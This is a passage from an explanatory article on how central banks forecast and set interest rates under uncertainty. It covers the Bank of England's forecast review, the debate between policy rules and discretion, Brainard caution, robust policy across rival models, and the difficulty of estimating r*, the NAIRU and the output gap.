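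Richard Davies of the London School of Economics proposed that the Bank and other British forecasters run their models on identical data with minimal judgment and share the results privately. They could then see whether they disagreed because of their models, their data or their judgments. Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* wanted the Bank to examine its errors in public.

### What the Bank has changed

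The Bank of England promised to act on all 12 recommendations, and in January 2026 it published the kind of public review Giles had asked for. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) also describes what has changed since Bernanke's visit. The MPC no longer presents the forecast as its "best collective judgement". Staff now propose a forecast, and a majority of MPC members must accept it as a reasonable baseline, which is a partial move towards staff ownership.

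COMPASS is still the central model. Since February 2025, staff have used a version that treats energy better. They have also made interest rates take effect faster in the model they use to compare policies, and they now review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. Work on wages, prices and inflation expectations, which Bernanke also asked for, is still under way.

Staff evaluated the forecasts made between February 2015 and August 2025 by comparing them with the average of outside forecasters and with three models: an autoregression, a vector autoregression and COMPASS without human judgment. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) explain the method and provide the code in *Learning from forecast errors*. They re-estimated each model using only the data available when the Bank made the corresponding forecast. They then tested for accuracy, bias and efficiency (whether forecasters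 could have done better with information they already had).

One year ahead, the autoregression's inflation errors were about 20% larger than the Bank's, and the vector autoregression's were about 10% larger, while COMPASS was about as accurate as the Bank. Two and three years ahead, COMPASS's errors were roughly 10% smaller than the Bank's. However, this version of COMPASS had been improved using what staff learned about energy during the surge. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), an evaluation from outside the Bank, also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks.

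The Bank did less well on unemployment, where the simple autoregression's errors one year ahead were about 20% smaller than the Bank's. The efficiency tests also suggested that the Bank could have made better use of available information when forecasting unemployment, wages and growth.

The next table shows the average error of the Bank's one-year forecasts in percentage points. A positive number means the outcome was higher than forecast.

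| | 2015–19 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Wage growth | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| GDP growth | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The bias in inflation forecasts appeared only after the pandemic, and a few very large shocks can produce such a bias even if the forecasting method is sound. The autoregression underpredicted inflation by even more, 3.3 points on average. The unemployment bias is harder to excuse, because it was in the same direction in both periods and an official evaluation had already found one in 2015.

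### The errors that outside shocks do not explain

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4% later that year. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. When staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, the error shrank by about 4 points. Higher export prices abroad explained almost 1 more point under the Bank's usual assumptions.

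Staff attribute perhaps another 2 points to export prices because British firms passed on import costs faster and more fully than usual. The Bank groups this with global factors, but it is partly a model error, since the forecasters misjudged both the shock and how domestic prices would respond to it.

Outside shocks explain much less of the later forecast errors. Forecasts made from August 2021 onwards underestimated inflation two years ahead by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and wage growth by nearly 3. Surprises in energy prices cannot account for this. Wholesale energy prices fell by more than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which should have made inflation lower than predicted.

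The Bank's main explanation is that high inflation raised wage demands, which kept inflation high. A British version of the Bernanke–Blanchard model suggests this feedback added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The MPC had already used judgment to allow for some of it, which reduced the forecast errors on average but did not remove them. Staff also think workers or firms may have made lasting changes to how they set wages and prices. It was too early to tell, because only five of the three-year forecasts made since August 2021 had come due.

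Two Bank economists, Derrick Kanngiesser and Tim Willems, had earlier looked for economic relationships that the Bank had misjudged. They checked whether correctly predicted changes in one variable tended to coincide with errors in another. If inflation is higher than forecast whenever forecasters correctly predict a rise in wages, for example, they are probably underestimating how much wages affect prices. In forecasts from 2011 to 2024, the Bank appeared to underestimate the effects on inflation of both higher wages and lower unemployment. It also appeared to underestimate how strongly and quickly higher interest rates reduce inflation, an error in the opposite direction. Correcting only the first two errors could therefore make its forecasts too high after a rise in rates. The results depend heavily on which years the analysis includes, so the Bank treats them as leads for further research.

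## Rules, caution and robustness when economic models disagree

A committee can look at several forecasts but must choose one policy rate. If its models imply different rates and past data can't show which model is right, better forecasting will not settle the choice. Some economists conclude that the committee should follow a simple rule and stop trying to anticipate where the economy is going. Others think it should keep using judgment but act more cautiously, or look for a robust policy, one that does tolerably well in every plausible model.

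### Friedman's fixed money growth

Milton Friedman argued that a central bank should let the money supply grow by the same percentage every year, whatever happened to the economy. He accepted that someone who understood the economy perfectly could do better, but he thought nobody did. He also thought monetary policy took effect after "long and variable lags", so a bank that created money to fight a recession might end up stimulating the next boom.

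Friedman had shown in 1953 how easily this can happen, using the arithmetic of variances that Bates and Granger later applied to forecasts. Let σ₁ measure the swings in national income that would occur without active policy, σ₂ the swings that policy adds, and ρ the correlation between the two. The variance of income is then:

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Policy steadies the economy only if ρ, the correlation between its effects on income and the original disturbances, is below −σ₂/(2σ₁), where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the disturbances and σ₂ is that of the policy effects. If policy moves income as much as the disturbances do, the correlation must be below −0.5. If the effects of a policy of that size arrive at random times, the correlation is zero and the variance of income doubles.

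The fixed-growth rule had its own weakness, which was that it depended on predictable velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands. Total spending equals the money supply multiplied by velocity. If money grows by 4% and velocity is steady, spending also grows by about 4%, enough for 3% more output and 1% inflation. If velocity falls by 4%, spending stays about the same. American velocity had risen fairly steadily for three decades, but it became erratic in the early 1980s, after banks began paying interest on ordinary cheque accounts and people kept more money in them. The Federal Reserve never adopted Friedman's rule, but it began trying to control money growth closely in 1979 and largely gave up in 1982.

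Rules based on the money supply also did poorly in models. John Taylor's *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993) describes a comparison of nine international models from institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the Fed. In these models, output and prices varied more when central banks set interest rates to keep the money supply or the exchange rate on target than when they responded directly to prices and output.

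### Rules as a way to keep promises

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a different case for rules in 1977, which holds even if the central bank knows exactly how the economy works. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The bank wants unemployment to be 4%. Its loss is the square of inflation's distance from target plus the square of unemployment's distance from 4%.

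| | Inflation above target | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank promises to hit its target and does so | 0 points | 5% | 1 |
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 0.5 points | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| People expect the bank to break its promise | 1 point | 5% | 2 |

Once people have agreed their wages, the bank does better by breaking its promise. Workers and firms expect this, so they build extra inflation into wages and prices in advance. If they expect inflation one point above target, returning to the target would push unemployment to 6% and raise the loss to 4. The bank therefore accepts the higher inflation, and no extra jobs are created. Taylor compares the advantage of a rule to that of cooperation in game theory.

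Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice-chairman in the mid-1990s, objected that he had never encountered this temptation there. In the example, the problem disappears if the bank aims for unemployment of 5%. His objection is fair for a bank that can resist political pressure for more jobs before an election, and it helps explain why many governments made their central banks independent instead of giving them a formula.

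### The Taylor rule

Taylor's 1993 paper proposed a rule that responds to the economy but is simple enough to check by hand. It uses the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing inflation up, as a percentage of the latter:

policy rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

The first 2 in the formula is the inflation target. The second is Taylor's estimate of the natural rate of interest (r*), the inflation-adjusted rate that would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy. If inflation is 2% and the output gap is zero, the rule gives a policy rate of 4%. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% below what the economy could produce, it gives 4 − 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 6.5%.

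Each extra point of inflation raises the prescribed rate by 1.5 points. If the rate rose by less than one point, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing would fall while the bank was trying to restrain spending.

Taylor chose round coefficients to make his rule easier to discuss, since researchers agreed on the form of such rules but not on the exact numbers. Even so, the formula closely matched Fed policy from 1987 to 1992, except for a rate cut after the October 1987 stock market crash. The rule depends on the output gap, which nobody can observe, and a two-point error in the gap moves the prescribed rate by a full point.

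### The case for discretion

Lars Svensson argued in 2003 that the Taylor rule, which has only two inputs, ignores most of what a central bank knows. Exchange rates, taxes and energy prices help to predict inflation, but none appears in the rule. He proposed that a bank instead commit to a goal, and use all its information and judgment to find an interest rate at which the forecasts for inflation and output look right. This approach is vulnerable to bad forecasts. If all of a bank's models wrongly predict that inflation will soon fall, the bank will think its rate is right, while a Taylor rule at least reacts to inflation that has already happened.

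Many countries now practise something close to Svensson's approach. Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called it "constrained discretion", in which the central bank has a public inflation target but considerable leeway in responding to events. In Britain, the governor must write an open letter to the government whenever inflation is more than one percentage point from the target. This addresses Kydland and Prescott's problem, because the public can see when the bank breaks its promise, but it doesn't help the committee decide which model to believe.

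Rules also fail in events their designers did not foresee. The Fed supplied extra reserves to banks after the 1987 crash, and Taylor accepted that it needed more than a simple rule to guide it in such cases. In his view, a rule is a plan that officials apply with judgment and keep for years, whereas under pure discretion they start from scratch at every meeting. He never intended a computer to set interest rates. In *Rules Versus Discretion* (2017), Taylor acknowledged that rules and discretion are hard to distinguish in practice.

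Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland nevertheless question the usual defence of discretion. In any one model, the best policy responds to every variable and every shock, so a simple rule always looks inferior. But they doubt that a real central bank could carry out such a complicated policy.

Historical evidence gives some support to rules. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) compares actual interest rates in nine countries with the rates that rules would have prescribed, using the data available to officials at the time. Countries whose policy stayed closer to a rule had more stable economies, especially more stable inflation. This could be because central banks find it easier to follow rules in calm times and depart from them in crises. The study tests for this by checking whether policy changed before stability did, but a central bank that foresees trouble may change its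 policy before the trouble starts.

In 2016 Taylor and other economists backed legislation that would have made the Fed choose a rule and justify any departure from it, according to *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate*. The legislation did not become law, so the Fed was free in 2021 to keep its rate near zero while common versions of the Taylor rule implied increases.

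### Acting less when the effect is uncertain

A committee that keeps its discretion must decide how strongly to act. In 1967 William Brainard, an economist at Yale, worked out how that decision should change when the strength of a policy's effect is uncertain, which is a form of parameter uncertainty. Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* gives the derivation for monetary policy.

Suppose inflation is *g* points above target. If the central bank acts by an amount *a*, inflation falls by *b* × *a*, but the bank doesn't know *b* exactly. It knows only that *b* has a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*. If the loss is the square of the remaining miss, the expected loss is:

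(*g* − *ma*)² + *s*²*a*²

The first term measures how far the bank expects to miss. The second measures the unpredictability that the bank creates by acting, and it grows with the size of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives the best action:

*a* = (*g* / *m*) × *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

A bank that was certain of the effect would act by *g* / *m*. An uncertain bank should multiply this by *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²). With a gap (*g*) of 2, a mean effect (*m*) of 1 and a standard deviation (*s*) of 0.5, the fraction is 1 / 1.25, or 80%, so the bank should act by 1.6 instead of 2.

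| Action | Squared average miss | Added unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bank aims to leave inflation 0.4 points too high because the last part of the full response adds more risk than it removes. Uncertainty about other influences on inflation, such as next year's oil price, doesn't change the best action because it adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the bank does.

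Brainard's result appealed to central bankers. Blinder advised them to work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty, "and then do less", according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999). Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) quotes Jerome Powell, then Fed chairman, comparing the principle to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength. But Blinder also admitted that the result is not robust, and Brainard had said that it applied only to certain kinds of uncertainty.

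### When caution fails

Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that uncertainty about how long inflation will last can justify a stronger response from a central bank rather than a weaker one. This uncertainty makes future inflation harder to predict when inflation is further from target, so the bank can make the future more predictable by bringing inflation close to target early. Roger Craine had reached a similar conclusion in 1979 with a simpler model, as *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) recounts.

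Barlevy's version of the problem shows why. Suppose that either 50% or 90% of inflationary pressure carries over from one quarter to the next, with equal probability, and the bank must choose a fixed share of last quarter's pressure to offset. If it knew that the carry-over was 70%, it would offset 70%. Because it doesn't know, it minimises its expected loss by offsetting 82%. At a carry-over of 90%, pressure builds up and is about four times as variable as at 50%, so offsetting too little at 90% does much more harm than offsetting too much at 50%.

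Caution can also change what the public expects. If firms and workers know that the bank will respond weakly, they raise prices and wages by more. Banque de France concludes that the cautious bank then has to raise interest rates just as much as a bolder one would have, but with inflation further from target. If people take time to recognise an inflationary shock, the bank can start somewhat slowly, but it must still eventually raise rates by the full amount.

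After inflation surged in the euro area, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen estimated in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (2024) that uncertainty about how wages, profits and prices behave called for larger early interest rate increases to insure against persistent inflation.

A committee therefore can't act on the instruction "be careful" alone. If it is unsure how strongly its policy works, it has a reason to do less, but if it is unsure whether inflation will fade without help, it has a reason to do more. Central banks were unsure about both in 2022.

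### Averaging the models or guarding against the worst

Brainard's bank accepts its model but is unsure of a number in it. Uncertainty about which model is right is harder to deal with. *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* (Brock, Durlauf and West, 2003) quotes John Maynard Keynes wondering whether seventy statisticians in separate rooms would produce the same results from the same data. They probably would not, so choosing the best-fitting model and ignoring the others hides a large part of the risk.

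Brock and colleagues recommend averaging losses across models. The policymaker gives each model a prior probability, updates it according to how well the model fits the data, and calculates the loss from each policy in every model. The best policy has the lowest average loss, weighted by the models' probabilities. In a later paper, *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, they applied this method to two families of models that differ in how people form expectations, with 64 versions of each, and concluded that the Taylor rule is fairly robust.

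Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent assume that policymakers often can't assign sensible probabilities. Borrowing from engineering, they treat one model as an approximation and consider all the models within a fixed statistical distance of it. They then choose the policy whose worst result across those models is least bad. Statisticians call this a minimax rule.

The two methods can lead to different choices. In the invented example below, inflation is high. In model A, people trust the bank, so inflation falls quickly and with little harm to the economy. In model B, inflation is persistent and a sharp rise in rates causes a deep recession. Given the data, model A has a 90% probability of being correct.

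| Policy | Loss in model A (90%) | Loss in model B (10%) | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise rates sharply | 2 | 30 | 4.8 | 30 |
| Raise rates gradually | 6 | 12 | 6.6 | 12 |

A committee that averages across the models raises rates sharply, while one that guards against the worst case raises them gradually. The second committee would make the same choice whether model B had a probability of 1% or one in a million, as long as it kept B on the list. Svensson's main criticism of worst-case policy was that very unlikely models can determine it.

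Defenders reply that this criticism assumes probabilities that, they say, nobody has. Barlevy concludes that no criterion is inherently correct without known probabilities, and that using a minimax rule depends on how much a policymaker fears the worst case. He also shows that a small change in assumptions can greatly change the minimax choice. Suppose inflation is 2 points above target and the bank knows only that each unit of action lowers it by between 0.01 and 1.99 points. The minimax choice is to act by 2. If the range widens slightly, to between −0.01 and 2.01 points, action might raise inflation, and the minimax choice is to do nothing. A bank that treated every value in the range as equally likely would act by about 1.5 in both cases.

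Neither method always favours caution. In the example with uncertain carry-over, the minimax bank offsets 77% of the pressure, less than the 82% that minimises expected loss but more than 70%.

The drawbacks of worst-case protection depend on the application. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, compared four models and found that full protection made average performance only moderately worse. They also calculated which prior probabilities would lead a committee that averages across models to choose the same policy, and found that most of the weight would have to go to the model with the highest losses. A committee can use this result to check whether it really holds those beliefs. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) tested worst-case policies in a simulated version of the American inflation of the 1970s. The policies helped only when they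 were tailored carefully to the errors the bank was likely to make, and the most general version was too strong.

### Testing simple rules in rival models

A committee can also test a rule that works well in one model by trying it in the others. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, did this with four models of the American economy, including a version of the Fed's own. For each model, they found the rules that gave the best combinations of stable inflation and stable output while limiting swings in interest rates. They then ran each model's best rules in the other three.

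Complicated rules, which respond to many variables or to several past quarters, did only slightly better than simple ones in the model that produced them. They typically did badly in other models because their extra terms were tailored to features of the original model. The most successful simple rules set the change in the policy rate instead of its level. If inflation is one point above target and the output gap is zero, the Taylor rule gives a rate of 5.5% and keeps it there while inflation stays the same. A rule for changes might raise the rate by half a point every quarter until inflation comes down.

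In all four models, rules that set the change in the interest rate performed much better than Taylor-type rules, which set its level. People in these models look ahead, so when the central bank starts raising rates, they expect the increases to continue for as long as inflation stays high, and long-term rates rise at once. Rules that set the change also don't require an estimate of the natural rate of interest.

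A second study by the same economists, *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (2003), added a fifth model and tested rules that respond to forecasts. Rules did well in every model if they used a forecast of inflation up to one year ahead, gave substantial weight to the current output gap and changed interest rates gradually. Rules based on more distant forecasts were less robust, and some allowed inflation to rise only because people expected it to. From these results, Levin and colleagues derived a benchmark rule by minimising the average loss with equal weight on each model. This is Brock and colleagues' method for a committee with no opinion about which model is right.

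These tests cover less disagreement than one might expect from five models, because in all five, people have rational expectations, prices adjust slowly, and money has no effect on output in the long run. Other economists have found that rules for changes in interest rates can destabilise models in which people base their expectations on past inflation, because rates keep rising long after they should have stopped.

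### An improbable model can still govern policy

The American inflation of the 1970s shows how a discredited model can continue to influence policy. By the early 1970s, unemployment and inflation were rising together, which contradicted the theory that a country could permanently buy lower unemployment with higher inflation, yet inflation stayed high until the early 1980s. In *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, Cogley and Sargent (2004) asked whether a sensible central bank might have known that the theory was probably wrong and still tolerated inflation.

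Economists simulated a central bank that used three models. In the first, higher inflation permanently lowers unemployment. In the second, the effect is temporary. In the third, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so the best policy is always to aim for zero inflation. The simulated bank started in 1960 with a probability of 98% on the first model and 1% on each of the others. Every quarter it received the actual US data, re-estimated the models, updated their probabilities and chose the level of inflation with the lowest average loss.

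The probability of the first model stayed close to 100% throughout the 1960s and then fell almost to zero within five years. The third model reached about 50% by 1973 and nearly 100% by 1975. Even so, the simulated bank did not aim for zero inflation. At the end of 1975, it planned to lower inflation from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years.

For most of the period before 1985, at least one of the two older models implied that unemployment would grow without limit if the bank held inflation at zero. The expected loss in that model was infinite, and it stayed infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so the averaging bank behaved like a minimax bank. The same effect can occur with finite losses. In the invented table above, if the loss from a sharp rise in model B were more than 48 instead of 30, a committee that averages would also choose the gradual rise, even though it is 90% sure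 that model B is wrong.

Changing the starting probabilities made almost no difference to the policy. The simulated bank moved close to zero inflation only after new data changed the two older models so that they no longer predicted a depression.

The predicted disasters arose because economists chose to estimate the older models by using unemployment to explain inflation. With 1975 data, the estimated cost of lowering inflation by one percentage point for two years was 58% of a year's output in the first model and 25% in the second. When Cogley and Sargent reversed the equations, using inflation to explain unemployment, the estimated cost fell almost to zero. A committee that bases its policy on an unlikely model therefore needs to examine the model's predicted loss as closely as its probability.

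The simulation shows that caution about rival models could have produced high inflation, but not that it did. The simulated bank often chose higher and more erratic inflation than actually occurred. Cogley and Sargent also point out that leading policy economists in 1978 still gave high probability to the older models. If Fed officials did too, they tolerated inflation because they believed those models, not as a precaution in case the models were right. Other economists blame the inflation on the Fed's slowness to notice that the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation holds steady, had risen.

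### Models missing from the list

All these methods assume that the true economy is close to one of the models on the list. When a committee averages models, the probabilities it assigns them must add up to 100%, so they measure only how the listed models compare with one another. Suppose a committee considers three models equally likely at first, then observes data that had a one in 1,000 chance under the first model and a one in 100,000 chance under each of the others. The first model now has a probability of 98%, even though the data were very unlikely under all three. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the listed models share.

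Hansen and Sargent's method covers many more possibilities, but only those within a chosen distance of the starting model. Barlevy points out that this boundary completely excludes some models that the data can hardly distinguish from those it includes. Moving the boundary often changes the worst case, and therefore the policy.

Adding models can create the opposite problem. Cogley and Sargent warn that a bank with enough exotic models may find no policy that avoids disaster in all of them. One remedy is to drop any model whose probability falls below a threshold. In their simulation, a threshold of a few per cent could have removed the two older models by the late 1970s and let the bank fight inflation sooner. But the same threshold would have excluded the third model in 1960, when the simulated bank gave it a probability of 1%.

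## Steering by quantities that cannot be observed

A committee that has settled on one model still has to estimate some of its inputs because they cannot be observed. The Taylor rule requires the natural rate of interest (r*) and the output gap, which economists calculate from an estimate of potential output (what the economy could produce). Versions that use unemployment instead of the output gap require the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady.

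These quantities determine whether a given policy rate is high or low. An inflation-adjusted rate of 2% restrains the economy if r* is 1% and stimulates it if r* is 3%. Waiting doesn't make the quantities observable, because all three describe what would have happened under conditions that may never have occurred. Statisticians can revise last year's output, but nobody will ever observe how much the economy could have produced. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) quotes an economist who wrote in 1931 that the natural rate is "like faith, it is seen by its works". On that view, a central bank learns that its rate was right only after prices have stabilised.

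### Inferring r* from output and inflation

Laubach and Williams (2001), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, developed the best-known method of estimating r*. In simplified form, it has three main equations:

output gap = effect of its two previous values − γ × (inflation-adjusted policy rate − r*) + random shock

inflation = effect of past inflation + κ × previous output gap + random shock

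r* = *c* × trend growth + *z*

Here γ measures how strongly interest rates affect output, and κ measures how strongly the output gap affects inflation. The term *z* covers everything other than growth that moves r*, such as how much households want to save. Potential output, trend growth and *z* can all drift over time.

Economists estimate the hidden quantities by running data on GDP, inflation and the policy rate through an algorithm called the Kalman filter. For each quarter of data, the filter forecasts output and inflation from its latest estimates, compares the forecasts with the data and revises the estimates by a fraction of the error. Suppose the estimate of r* is 2% and the central bank holds the inflation-adjusted rate at 1%. The equations then predict that output will rise above potential. If output is weak for one quarter, the filter treats most of the error as a random shock,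 but if output stays weak for years, it lowers its estimate of r*.

The data contain little information about how much r* moves. When Laubach and Williams applied the standard statistical method, it estimated zero variation in trend growth and *z*. That method is known to be biased toward zero when the true variation is small, so they had to set the amount of variation by another method. Even then, the 90% interval for trend growth included zero.

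*Unobservable no more* (Fiorentini, Galesi and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates a later version of the model with US data up to early 2025 and finds that γ and κ are both about 0.07. An inflation-adjusted rate one point above r* directly lowers output by 0.07% in a quarter, while the typical random shock to output is about 0.44%. An output gap of 1% moves inflation by 0.07 points, while the typical shock is 0.8 points. These effects are small compared with the shocks, which makes r* hard to estimate. If either γ or κ were exactly zero, nobody could recover r* even if they knew every other number in the model.

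The resulting standard error for r* is about 1.5 percentage points. If the central estimate is 1%, the 95% band runs from roughly −2% to 4%, which includes almost any value a policymaker might believe. Fiorentini and colleagues cut the standard error to about 1 point by assuming that the policy rate never differs permanently from the neutral rate. This assumption is plausible over decades, but the extra precision depends on it and would be misleading if a central bank had misjudged r* for many years.

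The pandemic made estimation even harder. Holston, Laubach and Williams (2023) changed the model so its filter gives less weight to data from 2020 to 2022, and added a temporary loss of supply linked to the strictness of lockdowns. They stopped estimating r* for Britain because the measured link between interest rates and output had become too weak. Their earlier British estimate of γ was only 0.009.

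### How uncertain the NAIRU and the output gap are

The NAIRU is easier to explain but no easier to pin down. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, first fitted a line to American data from 1962 to 1995:

change in inflation = 2.73 − 0.44 × previous year's unemployment rate

On the fitted line, inflation is steady when unemployment is 2.73 / 0.44, or 6.2%. The data show clearly that lower unemployment tends to raise inflation, but individual years lie far from the line, so the 6.2% estimate is uncertain. Between 1963 and 1995 there were nine years in which inflation barely changed, and unemployment in the year before each ranged from 3.8% to 7.5%.

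With a fuller model, Staiger and colleagues put the 95% interval for the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation holds steady, at 4.3% to 7.3% in the mid-1990s. A typical estimate of theirs for 1990 was 6.2%, with an interval of 5.1% to 7.7%. When they wrote, economists were arguing over whether the NAIRU was 5.5% or 6%, a debate they thought did little to inform monetary policy. They found that forecasters who assumed 4.5% and those who assumed 6.5% would have made similar predictions of inflation over the next year, so a year of data could hardly have shown which assumption was right.

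In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) reconstructed the output gap estimates that eight standard methods would have given officials in each quarter from 1966 to 1997, and compared them with estimates made by the same methods in 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. For five of the eight methods, the first estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, so officials would often have thought the economy was below potential when the later estimate put it above, or the reverse.

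Most of the error came from the difficulty of identifying a trend at the end of a series. Revisions to GDP data accounted for only part of it, so better statistics would not have solved the problem. If growth slows from 4% to 2% for a year, the economy may be in a temporary slump, or its potential may be growing more slowly. Data from later years help to distinguish the two, but the committee has to set rates before those data arrive. Adding inflation to the models didn't help, because economists then had more parameters to estimate.

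An unreliable estimate can still be useful if officials know how unreliable it is. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* makes this argument, reasoning that a later revision within the original margin of error is no surprise. But Orphanides and van Norden found that for two of the four models with calculated margins, revisions were larger than the margins implied.

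### A sensible rule with the wrong output gap

In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) argued that errors of this kind could explain much of the American inflation of the 1970s. John Taylor had shown that the Fed kept interest rates well below what the Taylor rule prescribed, which suggested that following the rule would have prevented the inflation. But his calculation used figures revised long afterwards. Orphanides applied the rule to the figures published at the time and got rates close to those the Fed set.

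Officials estimated potential output by assuming that the economy could keep growing as fast as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1970 the government put potential growth at 4.3% a year, but actual growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8%. Officials also thought unemployment could safely fall to 4%, but later estimates of the natural rate for the same period were near 6%. By the rule of thumb used then, each point of unemployment corresponded to three points of output, so this mistake alone could make potential output look 6% too high.

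Estimates of the output gap were about two percentage points too low in 1969 and more than ten points too low by 1975. Because the Taylor rule gives the gap a weight of one-half, the interest rate it prescribed was about one point too low in 1969 and more than five points too low by 1975. As much as half of the 1975 error arose because early data understated output.

The next table shows how a lasting six-point error in the estimated output gap raises inflation. In this example, output is at potential but officials think it is 6% below, and the true r* is 2%.

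| Inflation | Correct policy rate | Rate officials set | Inflation-adjusted rate they achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1% | −1% |
| 4% | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| 6% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 8% | 13% | 10% | 2% |

At 2% inflation, the officials' rate strongly stimulates an economy that needs no stimulus, so inflation rises. The officials follow the rule exactly and raise the policy rate faster than inflation, but the inflation-adjusted rate doesn't reach r* until inflation is 8%. Inflation then settles there, six points above target, the same size as the error in the gap.

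The FOMC's records contain direct evidence that the estimates influenced the committee's decisions. In August 1970, with inflation still above 4%, the committee eased policy further after splitting evenly over whether to do so. One governor supported easing because staff forecasts implied that output would be 5.5 to 6% below potential by the following spring. Herbert Stein, who advised President Nixon, later called the belief in a 4% natural rate the most serious error of Nixon's economic council.

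### Other explanations of the 1970s

Some economists blame a weak response to inflation instead. In 2000 Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 the Fed raised its rate by less than one point for each extra point of expected inflation, so the real cost of borrowing fell. In *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, Orphanides (2002) used Fed staff's forecasts from the time and found a response of about 1.5 points. If that is right, the Fed reacted firmly to the inflation it expected, but its forecasts were about one point too low on average.

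Other accounts stress ideas or politics. Some officials may have believed that higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment, as Cogley and Sargent's simulated bank did at first, but Stein and the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, had rejected that idea by the end of the 1960s. Many officials also blamed inflation on unions and large companies, and doubted that monetary policy could cure it without doing too much harm to the economy. That view helps explain why Nixon imposed wage and price controls in 1971. Nixon also pressed Burns for low interest rates before the 1972 election. Sharp rises in oil and food prices later added to inflation regardless of what the Fed did.

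A close match between actual rates and Orphanides's reconstructed rule can't rule out these explanations, because a Fed that gave in to political pressure might have set the same rates. The match also depends on which estimate of potential output officials believed. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, therefore turned to research on full employment published between 1970 and 1977. They point out that if a Taylor rule with a 2% inflation target describes policy in the 1970s, it is a doubtful guide for policy today.

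Orphanides's account is strongest for the early 1970s, when official estimates were badly wrong and few economists disputed them. It is weaker for the end of the decade, when the estimates had improved but inflation rose again. The explanations can also reinforce one another. In *The Decline of Activist Stabilization Policy*, Orphanides and Williams (2003) model how a series of mistakes about natural rates can unsettle the public's expectations of inflation, which makes later inflation harder to stop.

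### The opposite error in the 2010s

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed repeatedly overestimated the unemployment rate it needed to keep inflation in check. In January 2012, most FOMC members put the long-run unemployment rate between 5.2% and 6%. Unemployment fell below that range without pushing inflation up, and members kept lowering their estimates. By December 2019, their median estimate was 4.1%, while unemployment was about 3.5% and inflation was still below 2%.

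If an unemployment version of the Taylor rule moves the interest rate one point for each point of unemployment, lowering the NAIRU estimate from 5.6%, the middle of the 2012 range, to 4.1% reduces the prescribed rate by 1.5 points. The FOMC raised rates nine times between December 2015 and December 2018, partly because members thought the labour market was close to its limit. It then cut them three times in 2019. If the earlier estimates were too high, the error led to lost jobs and wages rather than excess inflation.

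Low inflation does not prove that the NAIRU had fallen that far, because a higher NAIRU would have produced the same data if inflation had become less sensitive to unemployment. Fiorentini and colleagues identify the same problem for r*: when κ is close to zero, inflation is a poor guide to how much spare capacity the economy has. The experience nevertheless contributed to the Fed's decision in 2020 to stop treating low unemployment alone as a reason to raise rates.

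### Responding to changes instead of levels

Rules that set the change in the policy rate, which did well in Levin and colleagues' models, don't need r*. Orphanides and Williams propose one that doesn't need the NAIRU either:

new rate = previous rate + *a* × (inflation − target) − *b* × (rise in unemployment)

If the NAIRU is 6% but officials think it is 4%, a Taylor rule with a weight of one on the unemployment gap sets the interest rate two points too low. A rule that sets only the change in the rate is unaffected. Money and Banking's *Living with uncertainty* explains that if natural rates move slowly, they cancel out when one period's Taylor rule is subtracted from the next.

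In the model Orphanides and Williams used, a rule designed for small measurement errors did badly when the errors were large, while a rule designed for large errors lost little when they were small. They therefore advise a central bank that doesn't know how wrong its estimates are to assume the errors are larger than they appear. Their simulations suggest that a rule based on changes could have considerably improved outcomes in the 1970s.

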